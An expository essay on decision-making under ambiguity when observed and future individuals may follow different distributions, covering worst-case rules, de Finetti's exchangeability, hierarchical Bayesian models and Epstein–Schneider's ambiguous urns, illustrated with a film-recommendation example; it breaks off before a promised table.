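# Revising Sets of Probability Distributions When Sampled Individuals May Not Be Alike

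## The problem of learning from people who may not be alike

Decision-makers often know the outcomes for some people and have to choose for others. A doctor reads the results of a drug trial before prescribing to patients outside it, and a parole board looks at statistics on earlier offenders. The usual statistical methods assume that one probability distribution describes everybody. Statisticians and economists have also studied the harder case in which the people already observed and the people still to come may follow different distributions, and the decision-maker does not know whether they do or by how much. She starts with a set of candidate probability distributions instead of one, and she needs a rule for revising that set when data come in.

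*Improving Robust Decisions with Data* (Cheng, 2026) illustrates the problem with Netflix users whose profiles match. The platform has shown a film to N users, each of whom clicked like or dislike, and must now decide how to recommend it to other users. Much of what shapes their taste happens offline, where the platform cannot observe it. The feedback may therefore come mainly from one type of user, while the people who will see the recommendation are mainly of another type.

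### Models, sets of models and the worst case

An *outcome* is what happens with one person, here a like or a dislike. A person's *marginal* is the probability distribution of that person's outcome. With only two possible outcomes, the probability of a like is enough to specify it. A *model*, which economists often call a "data-generating process", is one complete probability distribution over everyone's outcomes, observed and future. If outcomes do not influence one another, a model is fully described by a list of marginals P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, one per person. Such a model is *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed) if all the marginals are equal, and *independent but non-identical* if some differ.

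The *likelihood* of a model is the probability of the observed data under it. Suppose three users respond like, dislike, like. If everyone has marginal 1/3, the likelihood is 1/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, about 0.07; if everyone has marginal 3/5, it is 3/5 × 2/5 × 3/5, about 0.14. The second model fits better, but 0.14 is not the probability that it is right. To calculate that probability, the decision-maker would need probabilities for the models before seeing any data, which she may not have here. *Ambiguity* is uncertainty about which model is right that she does not express as a single probability. She starts with only an *initial set* of models she considers possible, and uses the data to choose from it a *revised set* to keep working with. Cheng assumes that the initial set contains the true model.

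With several models in play, every act has several expected payoffs, and the advice to maximise expected payoff no longer picks anything out. The *worst-case rule*, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler put forward in 1989 under the name maxmin expected utility, rates each act by the lowest of its expected payoffs over the set and chooses the act with the highest rating:

choose the act *f* that maximises min E_P[*f*], the minimum running over all models P in the set.

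The decision maker judges each act by its least favourable model, which may differ from act to act. Adding weighted mixtures of the models to the set does not affect her choice, because an average of expected payoffs never falls below the lowest of them. Adding one bleak model can change her choice, however far-fetched the model is, so much depends on which models the data allow her to drop.

### Random draws and arbitrary samples

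Varied people can still produce identically distributed data, depending on how they are sampled. Suppose half of the platform's users are certain to like the film and the other half like it with probability 3/5. If the platform picks users at random, with every user equally likely at each draw, the chance that a draw yields a like is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 3/5 = 4/5. This chance is the same for every draw, and the draws are independent, so the responses are i.i.d. with marginal 4/5, even though no single user has a 4/5 chance of liking the film. The marginal is the probability of a like before anyone knows which user will be drawn, so it averages over the differences between users. Cheng (2022), in *Robust Data-Driven Decisions Under Model Uncertainty*, an earlier version of the same work, notes in a footnote that under random sampling, an unobserved variable with the same distribution for every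 individual captures all the heterogeneity.

Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, describe a group's risk as the average of its members' risks, which is also the expected risk of a member picked at random. When all members are equally likely to enter the sample, the share of the sample with the outcome is a sound estimate of that average. A platform that draws both its test audience and its later audience this way can estimate the 4/5 and act on it without knowing who belongs to which half.

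Most samples do not arise like this. People who watch a film in its first week select themselves. If they all come from the enthusiastic half and the later audience comes from the other, the platform will see only likes at first and then a like rate of about 60%, with no sign of the change in the early record. Clinical trials have a similar weakness, since volunteers respond to medical or financial incentives and may differ from the patients who later take the drug. Cheng cites an article in *Nature* by Nicholas Schork, who found that many drugs prescribed based on traditional trials help only between 1 in 25 and 1 in 4 of those who take them. Sometimes there is no real sampling procedure. Epstein and Seo (2010), in *Symmetry of evidence without evidence of symmetry*, mention a policy-maker who chooses a policy for one country after observing how policies fared in other countries, which were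 not drawn at random from a larger group.

When people are selected in an arbitrary or unknown way, P₁₂ is the marginal distribution for whoever came twelfth, and the types may arrive in any order. Independent but non-identical models cover this case, where people vary and the selection method is unknown.

### Why a larger sample may not reveal the true model

When data are i.i.d., the share of likes settles near the common marginal by the law of large numbers, so a long sample is enough to distinguish the right model from the others. This breaks down once marginals may differ, partly because each person appears only once. A like from user 12 is compatible with a marginal of 1, 3/5 or 1/3, and there will be no second response from that user to narrow it down.

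It is not even obvious what the probability of a one-off outcome means. Imrey and Dawid sketch an answer for violent offenders. Each person has a threshold for responding violently, which fluctuates around a personal average, and faces a random number of provocations of random strength. What actually happens is one of many ways the person's life could have gone. They argue that some such model is necessary to give individual risk a meaning apart from group risk. Even with such a model, individual risk cannot be observed. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a scoring instrument, sorts offenders into nine categories, and of 116 offenders in the fifth category, 35% committed further violence. This is decent evidence about the category's average risk, but it is equally consistent with everyone having a 35% risk and with 35% being certain to reoffend while the rest had no risk at all.

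In 2007, Stephen Hart and colleagues tried to calculate a margin of error for an individual's risk. Their interval for a member of the fifth category was 3% to 91%, compared with 27% to 44% for the category as a whole. Imrey and Dawid reject the wider interval as a misuse of a formula for proportions. Calculating an interval for individual risks requires data or assumptions about how those risks vary within the group, which can't be obtained from a single outcome per member.

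The second difficulty is more serious for the platform because it concerns the users on whom the payoff depends. Suppose that under model A every user has marginal 3/5, while under model B users 1 to N have marginal 3/5 and all later users have marginal 1. Any record of the first N responses has the same probability under both models, so no statistical method can distinguish them from that record, however large N is. One dislike from user N + 1 would refute B, but the platform still couldn't use the longer sample to distinguish A from a model whose marginals switch to 1 just after that sample ends. As Cheng notes, the set of models in the film example contains such pairs at every sample size.

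### What people have to share

How much we can learn about the future from the sample depends on the initial set. The most permissive initial set contains every independent model, with each marginal free to take any value from 0 to 1.

No learning takes place within a single model of this kind. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, gives the example of a coin that has come up heads 75 times in 100 tosses. Most people would now lean towards heads on toss 101, but someone whose probability distribution treats the tosses as independent cannot, because under independence the first 100 results don't change the probability for the next. Similarly, applying Bayes' rule within any one independent model of the platform's users leaves the marginal of user N + 1 unchanged. The data can therefore make a difference only by removing models from the set.

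With the unrestricted set, removing models that make the data improbable does not help either. Suppose 90 of 100 users liked the film, and the platform removes every model under which that record was improbable, whatever the cut-off. The likelihood depends only on P₁ to P₁₀₀, so replacing all the later marginals of a surviving model with arbitrary values gives another model with the same likelihood. This model is also in the initial set, so it survives too. The revised set therefore still contains every possible future, from one in which all later users dislike the film to one in which they all like it, and under the worst-case rule the platform acts as if it had observed nobody.

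A restriction that ties the marginals of observed people to those of other people blocks this replacement. If all marginals must be equal, changing only the later ones takes the model out of the set, and 90 likes become strong evidence about user 101. A looser restriction permits weaker conclusions. Epstein and Seo describe a coin that different people toss. The coin's bias is the same on every toss, but technique varies from person to person in a way the observer understands poorly. Many tosses can teach her about the bias, but she may remain just as unsure about how the next person will toss.

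*Learning Under Ambiguity* (Epstein and Schneider, 2007) gives a numerical version. Each urn in a sequence holds five balls, black or white. One ball has the same colour in every urn, decided by a single fair coin toss at the start. For each urn, a new administrator who knows nothing of earlier urns or draws adds the other four balls, including at least one of each colour. The proportion of black balls in any urn is therefore between 2/5 and 4/5 if the shared ball is black, and between 1/5 and 3/5 if it is white. A long run of draws with three quarters black would show that the shared ball is black, but a run with half black fits either colour. Even an observer who knows the shared ball's colour can only place the next urn's proportion of black balls within a range 2/5 wide, and further draws do not narrow that range.

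Without the shared ball, there is nothing left to learn. Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *IID*, examine this limiting case with a sequence of unrelated coins. A person has the same scant information about each coin, and she learns nothing from the tosses because she does not understand how the coins differ well enough even to form a theory about it. A Bayesian with an i.i.d. prior also learns nothing, but because he is confident that the coins are identical and that he already knows how they behave.

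Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that in their 2007 model, the modeller decides at the outset which features are shared and which are not. They add that Bayesian learning models also fix this division in advance, but in an extreme form, because the decision-maker tries to identify an i.i.d. process and treats no varying feature as unlearnable. A dispute about what a sample shows about new people may therefore be a dispute about this division, and collecting more responses of the same kind may not resolve it.

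### The film example and its benchmark

Cheng's film example has a partial tie. Either every user likes the film with the same low probability, 1/3, or every user likes it with a high probability, which is 3/5 for some and 1 for others, in any pattern whatever. In symbols the initial set is

{(1/3)^∞} ∪ {3/5, 1}^∞,

where (1/3)^∞ is the i.i.d. model with marginal 1/3 throughout, and {3/5, 1}^∞ contains every sequence of marginals made up of those two values. What the users share is the answer to whether the film has low or high appeal, and a sample can bear on that. If the appeal is high, no sample of other users can show whether user N + 1 has marginal 3/5 or 1.

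The platform can recommend the film aggressively, say at the top of the front page, or mildly, further down the list. If *p* is the probability that a future user likes the film, the aggressive recommendation has an expected payoff of 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1, and the mild one has an expected payoff of *p*/2.

| | Like | Dislike | Expected payoff at *p* = 1/3 | at *p* = 3/5 | at *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
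| Aggressive | 2 | −1 | 0 | 4/5 | 2 |
| Mild | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 | 3/10 | 1/2 |

The aggressive recommendation is better whenever *p* exceeds 2/5. But both payoffs rise with *p*, so both acts have the same worst model, (1/3)^∞, under which the aggressive recommendation earns 0 and the mild one earns 1/6. The worst-case rule therefore selects the mild recommendation. This is the *benchmark decision*, the worst-case choice the platform makes without using the data to drop any model. Since every model in the set is independent, the N responses don't affect it, and the platform would still recommend mildly after a thousand likes in a row.

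If the film has high appeal, the platform gives up 1/2 per user by being this cautious when all future users have marginal 3/5, and 3/2 per user when all have marginal 1. Learning from the data could reduce this loss. But if the appeal is low and the platform misuses the data and rules out that possibility, it recommends aggressively and loses 1/6 per user compared with the benchmark.

Statisticians and economists disagree about how the responses should change the initial set. Bayesians in the tradition of Bruno de Finetti replace the set with one prior. If they judge people exchangeable, meaning that the order of outcomes does not affect their probability, they use observed frequencies to guide their forecasts for everyone else. Epstein, Schneider and Seo give each person the same set of possible likelihoods, to represent people who may differ even though the evidence does not distinguish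 them. Prior-by-prior updating applies Bayes' rule to every model and discards none, which in the film example leads back to the benchmark. Maximum likelihood updating keeps only the models under which the observed data were most probable, and a milder variant also keeps those that come close. Cheng would keep the models whose marginals, averaged over the people in the sample, are close to the observed frequency of likes.

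## One prior over interchangeable people

A Bayesian replaces the initial set with a single probability distribution over the models, called a *prior*, and revises it by Bayes' rule as responses come in. But the platform knows little about its users, so it's unclear where those probabilities should come from. Bruno de Finetti argued in 1937 that a modest judgement of symmetry fixes the form of the prior. The platform then only has to decide how probable it finds each possible long-run share of likes.

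### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

People are *exchangeable* for a decision-maker if she gives every reordering of the same outcomes the same probability. For example, if exactly one of three users dislikes the film, she must think that user equally likely to be the first, second or third. Reordering must also leave the probability unchanged for any finite number of users, observed or future. She may be sure that users' tastes differ, so long as a user's place in the list gives her no information about whether that user will enjoy the film. Epstein and Seo quote the statistician Mark Schervish, for whom the condition means only that "the labeling of random quantities is immaterial".

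De Finetti proved that a probability distribution P over an unlimited sequence of people is exchangeable if and only if it is a weighted average of i.i.d. models:

P(·) = ∫ ℓ^∞(·) dμ(ℓ).

Here ℓ is a possible marginal, ℓ^∞ is the i.i.d. model in which everyone has that marginal, and the *mixing measure* μ is a probability distribution over the possible marginals. P determines μ uniquely. With only likes and dislikes, ℓ reduces to one number θ, and any particular record with *k* likes among *n* users has probability

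∫ θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k) dμ(θ).

Under an exchangeable P, the share of likes converges to some limit with probability 1, and μ is the decision-maker's distribution for that limit. If she is 70% sure that more than half of all users will like the film, μ puts 0.7 of its weight above 1/2. The theorem does not require μ to be a prior over an unknown physical chance.

The sequence has to be unlimited. Suppose she knows that exactly one of two users will like the film but has no idea which. Her beliefs are exchangeable, but no mixture of i.i.d. models can reproduce them, because under any such mixture the two responses are at least as likely to match as to differ.

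Random sampling also produces i.i.d. data from varied people, but it requires a physical procedure for selecting them. By de Finetti's theorem, a decision-maker's judgement that people are exchangeable is enough to give a mixture of i.i.d. models, which is why the economist David Kreps calls the result "the fundamental theorem of (most) statistics". Epstein and Seo, who also quote Kreps, object that combining exchangeability with expected utility amounts to treating people as identical.

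Mixing also restores learning. Dawid's coin-tosser could learn nothing within one independent model, but once she averages over several values of θ, each outcome changes their weights. Suppose μ is uniform, so that every θ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. The first user then likes the film with probability 1/2, and if that user does, the second likes it with probability 2/3. After 60 likes from 100 users, Bayes' rule multiplies the uniform density by θ^60 (1 − θ)^40, and the average of θ under the result is

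(60 + 1)/(100 + 2) = 61/102, about 0.598.

With the payoffs from the film example, the aggressive recommendation has an expected payoff of 3 × 61/102 − 1, or about 0.79, compared with 0.30 for the mild one. The platform would switch to the mild recommendation only if 39 or fewer of the 100 users had liked the film.

A sceptic whose prior matches the uniform one plus eight imaginary dislikes starts with a forecast of 1/10 and moves to 61/110, about 0.55, after the same 100 responses. After 6,000 likes from 10,000 users, the forecasts from the sceptic's prior and the uniform prior are both 0.600 to three decimal places. The American statistician Leonard Savage gave general conditions under which the effect of the prior fades in this way as data accumulate. For a Bayesian, this largely resolves the worry that priors are arbitrary, provided that nobody's prior excludes the truth.

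### Why a single distribution

De Finetti used bets to argue for having definite probabilities. Suppose a manager will pay up to 0.70 for a ticket worth 1 if user 101 likes the film, and up to 0.40 for a ticket worth 1 if user 101 dislikes it. A bookmaker who sells her both collects 1.10 and pays out 1 whatever happens. She can rule out such sure losses only if her prices obey the rules of probability. David Lewis extended the argument to learning by showing that someone who plans to change her prices by any rule other than Bayes' rule also exposes herself to a sure loss.

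Savage argued from preferences instead. His best-known axiom, the sure-thing principle, requires someone who would prefer one act to another whether or not an event happened to prefer it before knowing whether the event happens. He showed that anyone who satisfies this and several further axioms chooses as if she were maximising expected utility under one prior. The response she would choose in advance for each possible record is then the one she will still want when she sees that record. I. J. Good added in 1967 that free data can never lower the expected payoff of her decisions, as calculated from her own prior.

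The betting argument is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that she has one price at which she will either buy or sell. In the film example, user 101's marginal lies somewhere between 1/3 and 1. She could refuse to pay more than 1/3 for the ticket on a like and refuse to sell it for less than 1, and no bookmaker could exploit her. She can therefore avoid sure loss without having a single prior, although she will turn down many bets that a Bayesian would take. Savage's axioms require a single prior, and people who use the worst-case rule have to reject at least one of them. Epstein and Seo, for instance, relax the Independence Axiom of expected utility.

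### How Bayesians model differences between people

Labels sometimes carry information. If the keenest viewers watch a film in its first week, the platform has reason to expect a different share of likes from later viewers, so people in the two groups are not exchangeable with each other. De Finetti handled such cases with *partial exchangeability*, which treats people as exchangeable within each group but not across groups. Each group then has its own long-run frequency, and the prior is a joint distribution over those frequencies.

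How much one group's record changes the forecast for another depends on how strongly the prior links their frequencies. Suppose the platform assigns a 50% chance that early and late viewers share one frequency, and otherwise treats their frequencies as independent. In both cases, each group's frequency has a uniform prior. After 60 likes from 100 early viewers, the platform's forecast for a late viewer is about 0.55, halfway between 61/102 and 1/2. The early record doesn't change the 50% chance of a shared frequency, because the record is equally probable whether or not the two groups share one. The platform would need responses from late viewers to revise that chance.

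With many groups, the platform can learn the strength of the tie between them. In a *hierarchical model*, each group's parameter comes from a common distribution whose centre and spread are unknown and have their own priors. If the observed groups are similar, the estimated spread shrinks, and the forecast for any one group relies more on the others.

The same construction works for individuals in principle, with a separate θ for each user. But when each user gives only one like or dislike, the probability of a record depends only on the average of the common distribution, so the analyst cannot tell from these records how much individuals differ. The same was true of the offenders who shared a risk category. To estimate the spread, the analyst needs repeated outcomes for each unit, which sites or groups can provide.

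### Seven trials of microcredit

*Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (Meager, 2019) applied a hierarchical model to seven randomised trials of wider access to microcredit, meaning small loans to poor households. The trials took place in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia, Morocco and the Philippines. Five trials randomised access by community and two by individual applicant. Average interest rates ranged from 12% a year in Ethiopia to 100% in Mexico. A policymaker in an eighth country would want to know what to expect there.

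The basic model, which Donald Rubin introduced in 1981, has two levels:

τ̂_k ~ N(τ_k, se_k²) and τ_k ~ N(τ, σ²).

The reported estimate τ̂_k for site *k* varies around the site's true effect τ_k with standard error se_k, because each trial observed only a sample of households. The true effects vary around an overall average τ with standard deviation σ. If σ is zero, all sites have the same effect, and the analyst should pool the data completely. In the limit as σ grows, data from one site provide no information about the effect at another. Most other methods assume one of these extremes, but the hierarchical model estimates σ from the data.

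The result is partial pooling. For given τ and σ, the best estimate for site *k* is ω_k τ + (1 − ω_k) τ̂_k, where

ω_k = se_k² / (σ² + se_k²).

Suppose a trial reports a gain of 40 dollars with a standard error of 20, σ is 10, and the general average is 7. Then ω_k is 0.8 and the estimate falls from 40 to 13.6, because most of the apparent difference from other sites is probably noise.

Meager used the original household records to fit a fuller version, which also allowed a site's treatment effect to depend on how well its untreated households were doing. The table compares its results with those of a regression that assumes one common effect. Figures are in dollars adjusted for purchasing power, per household per two weeks, with 95% intervals in brackets.

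| Outcome | One common effect | Hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|
| Business profit | 7.3 (−1.8 to 16.3) | 6.8 (−3.0 to 24.5) |
| Business revenue | 22.5 (4.6 to 40.4) | 14.5 (−1.4 to 43.5) |
| Spending on "temptation goods" | −0.6 (−1.1 to −0.2) | −0.8 (−3.3 to 1.3) |

An average gain of about 7 dollars is small compared with the 95 dollars of profit that untreated households made. The effects on revenue and temptation goods would have been statistically significant in the regression, but both intervals included zero once the model allowed for differences between sites.

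On average over six outcomes and several measures, Meager attributes about 60% of the observed variation between sites to sampling error, so the true effects differ less than the raw estimates do. The remaining differences still matter for the next site, where the effect on profit has a 25% chance of being negative and a 25% chance of exceeding 11 dollars. A working-paper version, *Understanding the Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (Meager 2015), gives a 95% interval of −16 to 40 dollars for that site, compared with −2 to 17 from the common-effect regression.

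Seven sites are few for estimating a spread, so the priors matter. Meager used a deliberately strong prior on the correlation between treatment effects and control-group averages. The paper reports that the model is somewhat sensitive to such choices, but that the final results were similar under alternative priors and when any single study was left out.

The forecast also depends on the eighth site being exchangeable with the other seven. Meager says that this assumption may not hold in places where nobody could plausibly have run a randomised trial, and leaves policymakers to judge whether their setting is comparable. Conditioning on known differences would relax the assumption, but there were at least as many relevant features, such as interest rate and loan size, as sites. Meager could therefore only rank the features by how well they predicted the effects. The analysis was more informative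 about households, for which there were many more observations. Households without previous business experience gained almost no profit at any site, while the effects on those with experience were larger on average and varied much more from place to place.

### When every person may have a different marginal

Meager's model links the sites through a common distribution. A Bayesian could instead put a prior directly on sequences of marginals, such as those in the film example, and hope that updating by Bayes' rule will identify the true sequence. Joseph Doob's theorem supports this hope for i.i.d. models: the posterior concentrates on the true parameter, except possibly for a set of parameter values with prior probability zero.

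Choi and Ramamoorthi (2008), in *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions*, examined whether this carries over to data that are independent but not identically distributed. They showed that it does exactly when, leaving aside models with total prior probability zero, someone who saw the entire infinite record could tell which model produced it. Formally, each remaining model must have a set of infinite records that has probability 1 under that model, and no two of these sets may overlap.

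Their counterexample is a regression in which observation *i* equals βx_i plus standard normal noise, and the squares of the known numbers x_i have a finite sum. If x_i = 1/i, for instance, that sum is about 1.64, so the infinite sequence carries less information about β than two observations with x = 1. The posterior therefore stays spread out no matter how much data arrives.

As Cheng notes in the 2022 paper, the film example also fails the condition because each user responds only once. A Bayesian can accept this because the platform doesn't need to know the marginals of past users. It mainly needs to know whether the film has low or high appeal. A long record distinguishes these possibilities, but whether the posterior concentrates on the right one depends on how the prior spreads its weight over the sequences.

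In an appendix, Cheng gives equal prior probability to every pattern of marginals in the sample. Each of the N users can have marginal 3/5 or 1, which gives 2^N patterns. In one further pattern everyone has marginal 1/3, so each pattern gets prior probability 1/(2^N + 1). If the film really has low appeal and a third of the users like it, the posterior probability of the true model goes to zero as N grows.

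The prior causes this, because each additional user doubles the number of high-appeal patterns and so roughly halves the prior odds on low appeal. Averaged over all their patterns, the high-appeal models give the data the same probability as an i.i.d. model with marginal 4/5, the midpoint of 3/5 and 1, so the record multiplies the odds on low appeal by only 5/3 per user. The net factor is 5/6 per user, so after 10 likes from 30 users the odds on low appeal, which is the truth, are about 1 to 237.

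If the platform instead gives low appeal a fixed prior probability of 1/2 and divides the rest evenly among the high-appeal patterns, the same 30 responses leave odds of about 4.5 million to 1 in favour of low appeal, the true hypothesis. Even a fixed prior probability of one in a million would make low appeal more probable than high appeal. The fixed prior also works if the film has high appeal and everyone has marginal 3/5, the case hardest to tell apart from low appeal. The odds on high appeal then grow by about 4.5% per user.

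A Bayesian can fairly add that Cheng's equal weights are not a single prior, because they make the probability of low appeal 1/3 if the platform plans to ask one user and 1/1025 if it plans to ask ten, although the film is the same. Cheng acknowledges that the prior probability of the truth also vanishes, and that a platform maximising expected payoff under these weights would make the same choice with or without the data. In the abstract of the 2026 version, Cheng names only maximum likelihood as a common method that may lead to worse decisions. That method fails in the film example without using any prior.

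### A consistent prior that still misleads

Cheng's other example uses a single prior that is consistent across sample sizes. The initial set is {0.4, 0.5}^∞ ∪ {0.6, 1}^∞. In the lower set, each user has a marginal of 0.4 or 0.5, and in the upper set, each has a marginal of 0.6 or 1. Each set has prior probability 1/2, and within each set every user is equally likely to have either value, independently of the others. The lower set as a whole therefore behaves like an i.i.d. model with marginal 0.45, and the upper set like one with marginal 0.8.

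Now suppose every user in fact has marginal 0.6. This model belongs to the upper set, yet the posterior settles on the lower one. Cheng appeals to a result that Robert Berk published in 1966: when the prior leaves out the true distribution, the posterior concentrates on whichever of the available distributions has the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from it. This is the average amount per person, computed under the truth, by which the log-probability of the data under the true distribution exceeds that under the alternative. For marginal 0.45 it is

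0.6 ln(0.6/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.55), about 0.045,

and for marginal 0.8 it is

0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2), about 0.105.

After 60 likes from 100 users, the difference of about 0.06 per person makes the odds roughly 380 to 1 in favour of the wrong set.

The mistake affects decisions. Suppose one act pays 1 if the next user likes the film and 0 otherwise, and another pays 0.55 for certain. Before seeing any data, the Bayesian expects 0.625 from the bet and takes it. After a long record he expects about 0.45, so he switches to the certain payment and gives up a bet whose true expected payoff is 0.6. Good's theorem still holds, because it concerns the average over records, weighted by the prior, and this prior gives probability zero to a long-run share of 60%.

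Giving each user's two possible marginals equal odds amounts to a confident claim about their proportions over many users, though it may look like an expression of ignorance. Given the upper set, the prior assigns more than 99% probability to between 45% and 55% of the first 1,000 users having marginal 1. The true model is in the initial set, but the prior gives its proportions almost no probability. Misspecification need not do this much damage. *Posterior consistency in misspecified models for i.n.i.d response* (2014) derives conditions under which the posterior concentrates around the true parameter even though the assumed densities are wrong and the responses are not identically distributed.

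The Bayesian can fix this by treating λ, the share of users with the higher marginal in whichever set applies, as unknown and giving it a uniform prior. The upper set then covers every average marginal from 0.6 to 1, and the lower set every average from 0.4 to 0.5. With 60 likes from 100 users, the odds now favour the upper set by about 5 to 1, and with 600 from 1,000, by about a billion to 1. Even after 100 responses, the forecast for the next user is about 0.61, so the Bayesian correctly keeps the bet. This is again a hierarchical model, in which the Bayesian learns the mixture of types.

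The repaired prior still assumes that λ is the same for sampled and later viewers. If the early viewers are all enthusiasts and the later ones are not, as in the first-week example, the forecast for later viewers approaches 1, which is far too high. The platform can allow for this difference by giving later viewers their own proportion, but it then needs a prior probability that the two proportions are equal, and the early responses cannot change that probability.

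Two Bayesians might give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the proportion of likes being the same among early and later viewers. If it isn't the same, both treat the later proportion as uniform and unrelated to the early one. After a long run of likes from early viewers, their forecasts for a later viewer are about 0.98 and 0.82. If the certain payment were 0.9, the first would bet and the second would not, and they would still disagree after a million more early responses.

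## People who cannot be told apart but may still differ

The two Bayesians who disagreed about later viewers each had to put a number on whether early and late viewers are alike, although their data had no bearing on it. The statistician Peter Walley argued in 1991 that using a single prior conflates two kinds of symmetry. We have *symmetry of evidence* about two people if we know the same things about both, and *evidence of symmetry* if something we know suggests that they are alike. A platform has symmetry of evidence about any two users with matching profiles. It would also have evidence of symmetry if, for example, the two had agreed about the last 200 films they both watched.

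### Where exchangeability goes too far

Epstein and Seo accept exchangeability as a way to express symmetry of evidence. In their example, different people toss a coin. The observer knows the same about everyone's technique, so she doesn't mind which toss a bet is on, but she may still worry that technique varies from person to person. In 2003, Epstein and Schneider described such cases as indistinguishable but not identical.

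The same worry arises in research on why some countries grow faster than others. An economist writes the growth rate of country *i* as β·x_i + ε_i, where x_i lists the country's known features and the residual ε_i covers everything else. Standard methods treat the residuals as i.i.d. William Brock and Steven Durlauf objected in 2001 that theories of growth are too open-ended for anyone to list every way countries might differ. They called the usual practice "a major source of skepticism about the empirical growth literature" and put part of the blame on exchangeability. Epstein and Seo defend exchangeability, since an analyst with the same evidence about two residuals has no reason to treat them differently, and blame expected utility instead.

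An exchangeable Bayesian can believe that users differ, and even have a prior over how much, but she bets exactly like someone who thinks all users share one unknown marginal. She may see nothing wrong with that, because she has no idea which users have the higher marginals. The dispute is over whether someone who also has no idea how the differences are distributed may reasonably want protection against them.

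### Three sets of urns

Epstein and Schneider use three scenarios to argue that she may. Every urn holds five balls, and a fair coin toss decides whether one of them, the coin ball, is black or white. In the *risky urn*, the other four balls are two black and two white. In the *fixed ambiguous urn*, the observer is told only that the other four include at least one of each colour. In both cases she sees repeated draws with replacement from a single urn. In the *refilled urns*, described earlier, only the coin ball stays the same, and a new administrator chooses the other four under the same rule before each draw.

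A bet pays 1 if the next ball has the chosen colour. Epstein and Schneider expect that, before any draws, people will prefer the risky urn to the fixed ambiguous urn, whether they bet on black or white. Daniel Ellsberg made this pattern famous in 1961. This preference should continue after a few draws, provided that both urns have produced the same record, and then fade. Because the composition of the fixed urn never changes, the observer can learn it from a long record and should eventually be indifferent between the two urns.

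With the refilled urns, the observer's preference for the risky urn should never fade, because she learns nothing from past draws about what the next administrator will do. She also has no reason to expect the share of black draws to approach a fixed value.

Before any draws, the fixed ambiguous urn and the refilled urns look the same, so she should be indifferent between them. After one black draw from each, Epstein and Schneider think she should prefer to bet on black from the fixed urn, because the draw is better evidence about an urn that stays the same than about one that somebody is about to refill. They expect her to keep this preference even after long identical records from both.

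No single exchangeable prior produces all these choices. A Bayesian who prefers the risky urn for a bet on black must think black less likely in the ambiguous urn, so she must think white more likely there and prefer the ambiguous urn for a bet on white. The last comparison is less of a problem for her. Suppose she thinks one, two or three black balls among the other four equally likely, and treats each refill as independent. After one black draw, she gives black a probability of 0.57 in the fixed urn and 0.52 in the next refilled urn, so she too would choose the fixed urn for a bet on black, but she would choose the refilled urn for a bet on white. Only someone averse to ambiguity would prefer the fixed urn for both colours.

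### What she can learn and what she cannot

The 2007 model by Epstein and Schneider divides the unknown into two parts. A *parameter* θ stands for whatever all the draws have in common, which the decision-maker tries to learn. She may begin with several priors over θ, which form a set M₀. Everything that varies from draw to draw goes into a set of *likelihoods* 𝓛. Each likelihood ℓ in the set gives a marginal ℓ(·|θ) for every value of θ, and any of them might apply to any draw. After *t* draws, her set of probability distributions for the next draw is

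{ ∫ ℓ(·|θ) dμ(θ) : μ in M_t, ℓ in 𝓛 }.

M_t is the set of updated opinions about θ. To find it, she combines each prior with each possible sequence of likelihoods, discards the combinations that explain the record poorly, and applies Bayes' rule to the rest. The discarding test is a form of likelihood-ratio updating. She may therefore change her mind about what past administrators did, but for the next draw she always uses the whole of 𝓛 again.

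The risky urn needs one prior and one likelihood, which is the ordinary Bayesian model. The fixed ambiguous urn needs several priors over its composition but only one likelihood. For the refilled urns, θ is the colour of the coin ball. Their model has a single prior, which gives each colour probability 1/2, and several likelihoods, which represent what an administrator might do.

The table gives the value of each bet under the worst-case rule. The observer allows for every permitted composition and drops an explanation only if the record is less than a tenth as probable under it as under the best explanation.

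| Record so far | Bet on | Risky urn | Fixed ambiguous urn | Refilled urns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No draws | black | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| | white | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| One black draw | black | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| | white | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Very long, 60% black | black | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| | white | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The values reproduce all the choices that Epstein and Schneider consider reasonable. After the long record, she is sure that the coin ball in the refilled urns is black, but the next urn may still contain two, three or four black balls. Without the test of fit, she would discard nothing, so she would also have to allow for the possibility that the coin ball is white and the administrators added three black balls every time. A bet on black would then be worth only 0.20.

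More data can also make her less sure for a while. She starts with a probability of exactly 1/2 that the coin ball in the refilled urns is black. After five draws, three of them black, that probability can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, depending on what she supposes the administrators did. Although the ambiguity in 𝓛 remains, Epstein and Schneider prove that the range eventually shrinks to a single value if θ has finitely many possible values, the observed frequencies converge, and one value of θ explains them best.

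The modeller chooses how much ambiguity remains. Epstein and Schneider apply the model to an investor in American shares whose average monthly return is θ + λ_t. The investor can learn θ, but λ_t represents poorly understood influences and can take any value from −0.001 to 0.001. Even with an endless record of returns, the investor could only narrow the average annual return on shares over a safe asset to a range of 2.4 percentage points. They chose 0.001 to express how much an investor might expect never to understand, and did not estimate it from returns.

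They also had no counterpart to de Finetti's theorem. They defended their model as a more plausible account of how people think about complicated environments.

### Two generalisations of de Finetti's theorem

Epstein and Seo proved the missing theorems in 2010. They start from choices between bets and their mixtures. Suppose one bet pays 1 if toss 1 gives heads and toss 2 gives tails, and another pays 1 for tails and then heads. Someone with the same evidence about both tosses finds the two bets equally good. A half-and-half mixture of the bets pays 1/2 if either sequence occurs. Payoffs are in units of utility, so spreading the payoff over both sequences has no value in itself. The Independence Axiom of expected utility therefore implies that the mixture is as good as each bet.

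Now suppose the observer fears that tossing technique varies. The bet on heads followed by tails does badly if the first person's technique favours tails and the second's favours heads, but the bet on tails followed by heads does well in that case. Mixing the two bets protects her against this variation, so she may strictly prefer the mixture to either bet alone.

The next table shows the value of such bets under the worst-case rule for three views of the coin: every toss has marginal 1/2, all tosses share one unknown marginal between 1/3 and 2/3, and each toss has its own marginal in that range.

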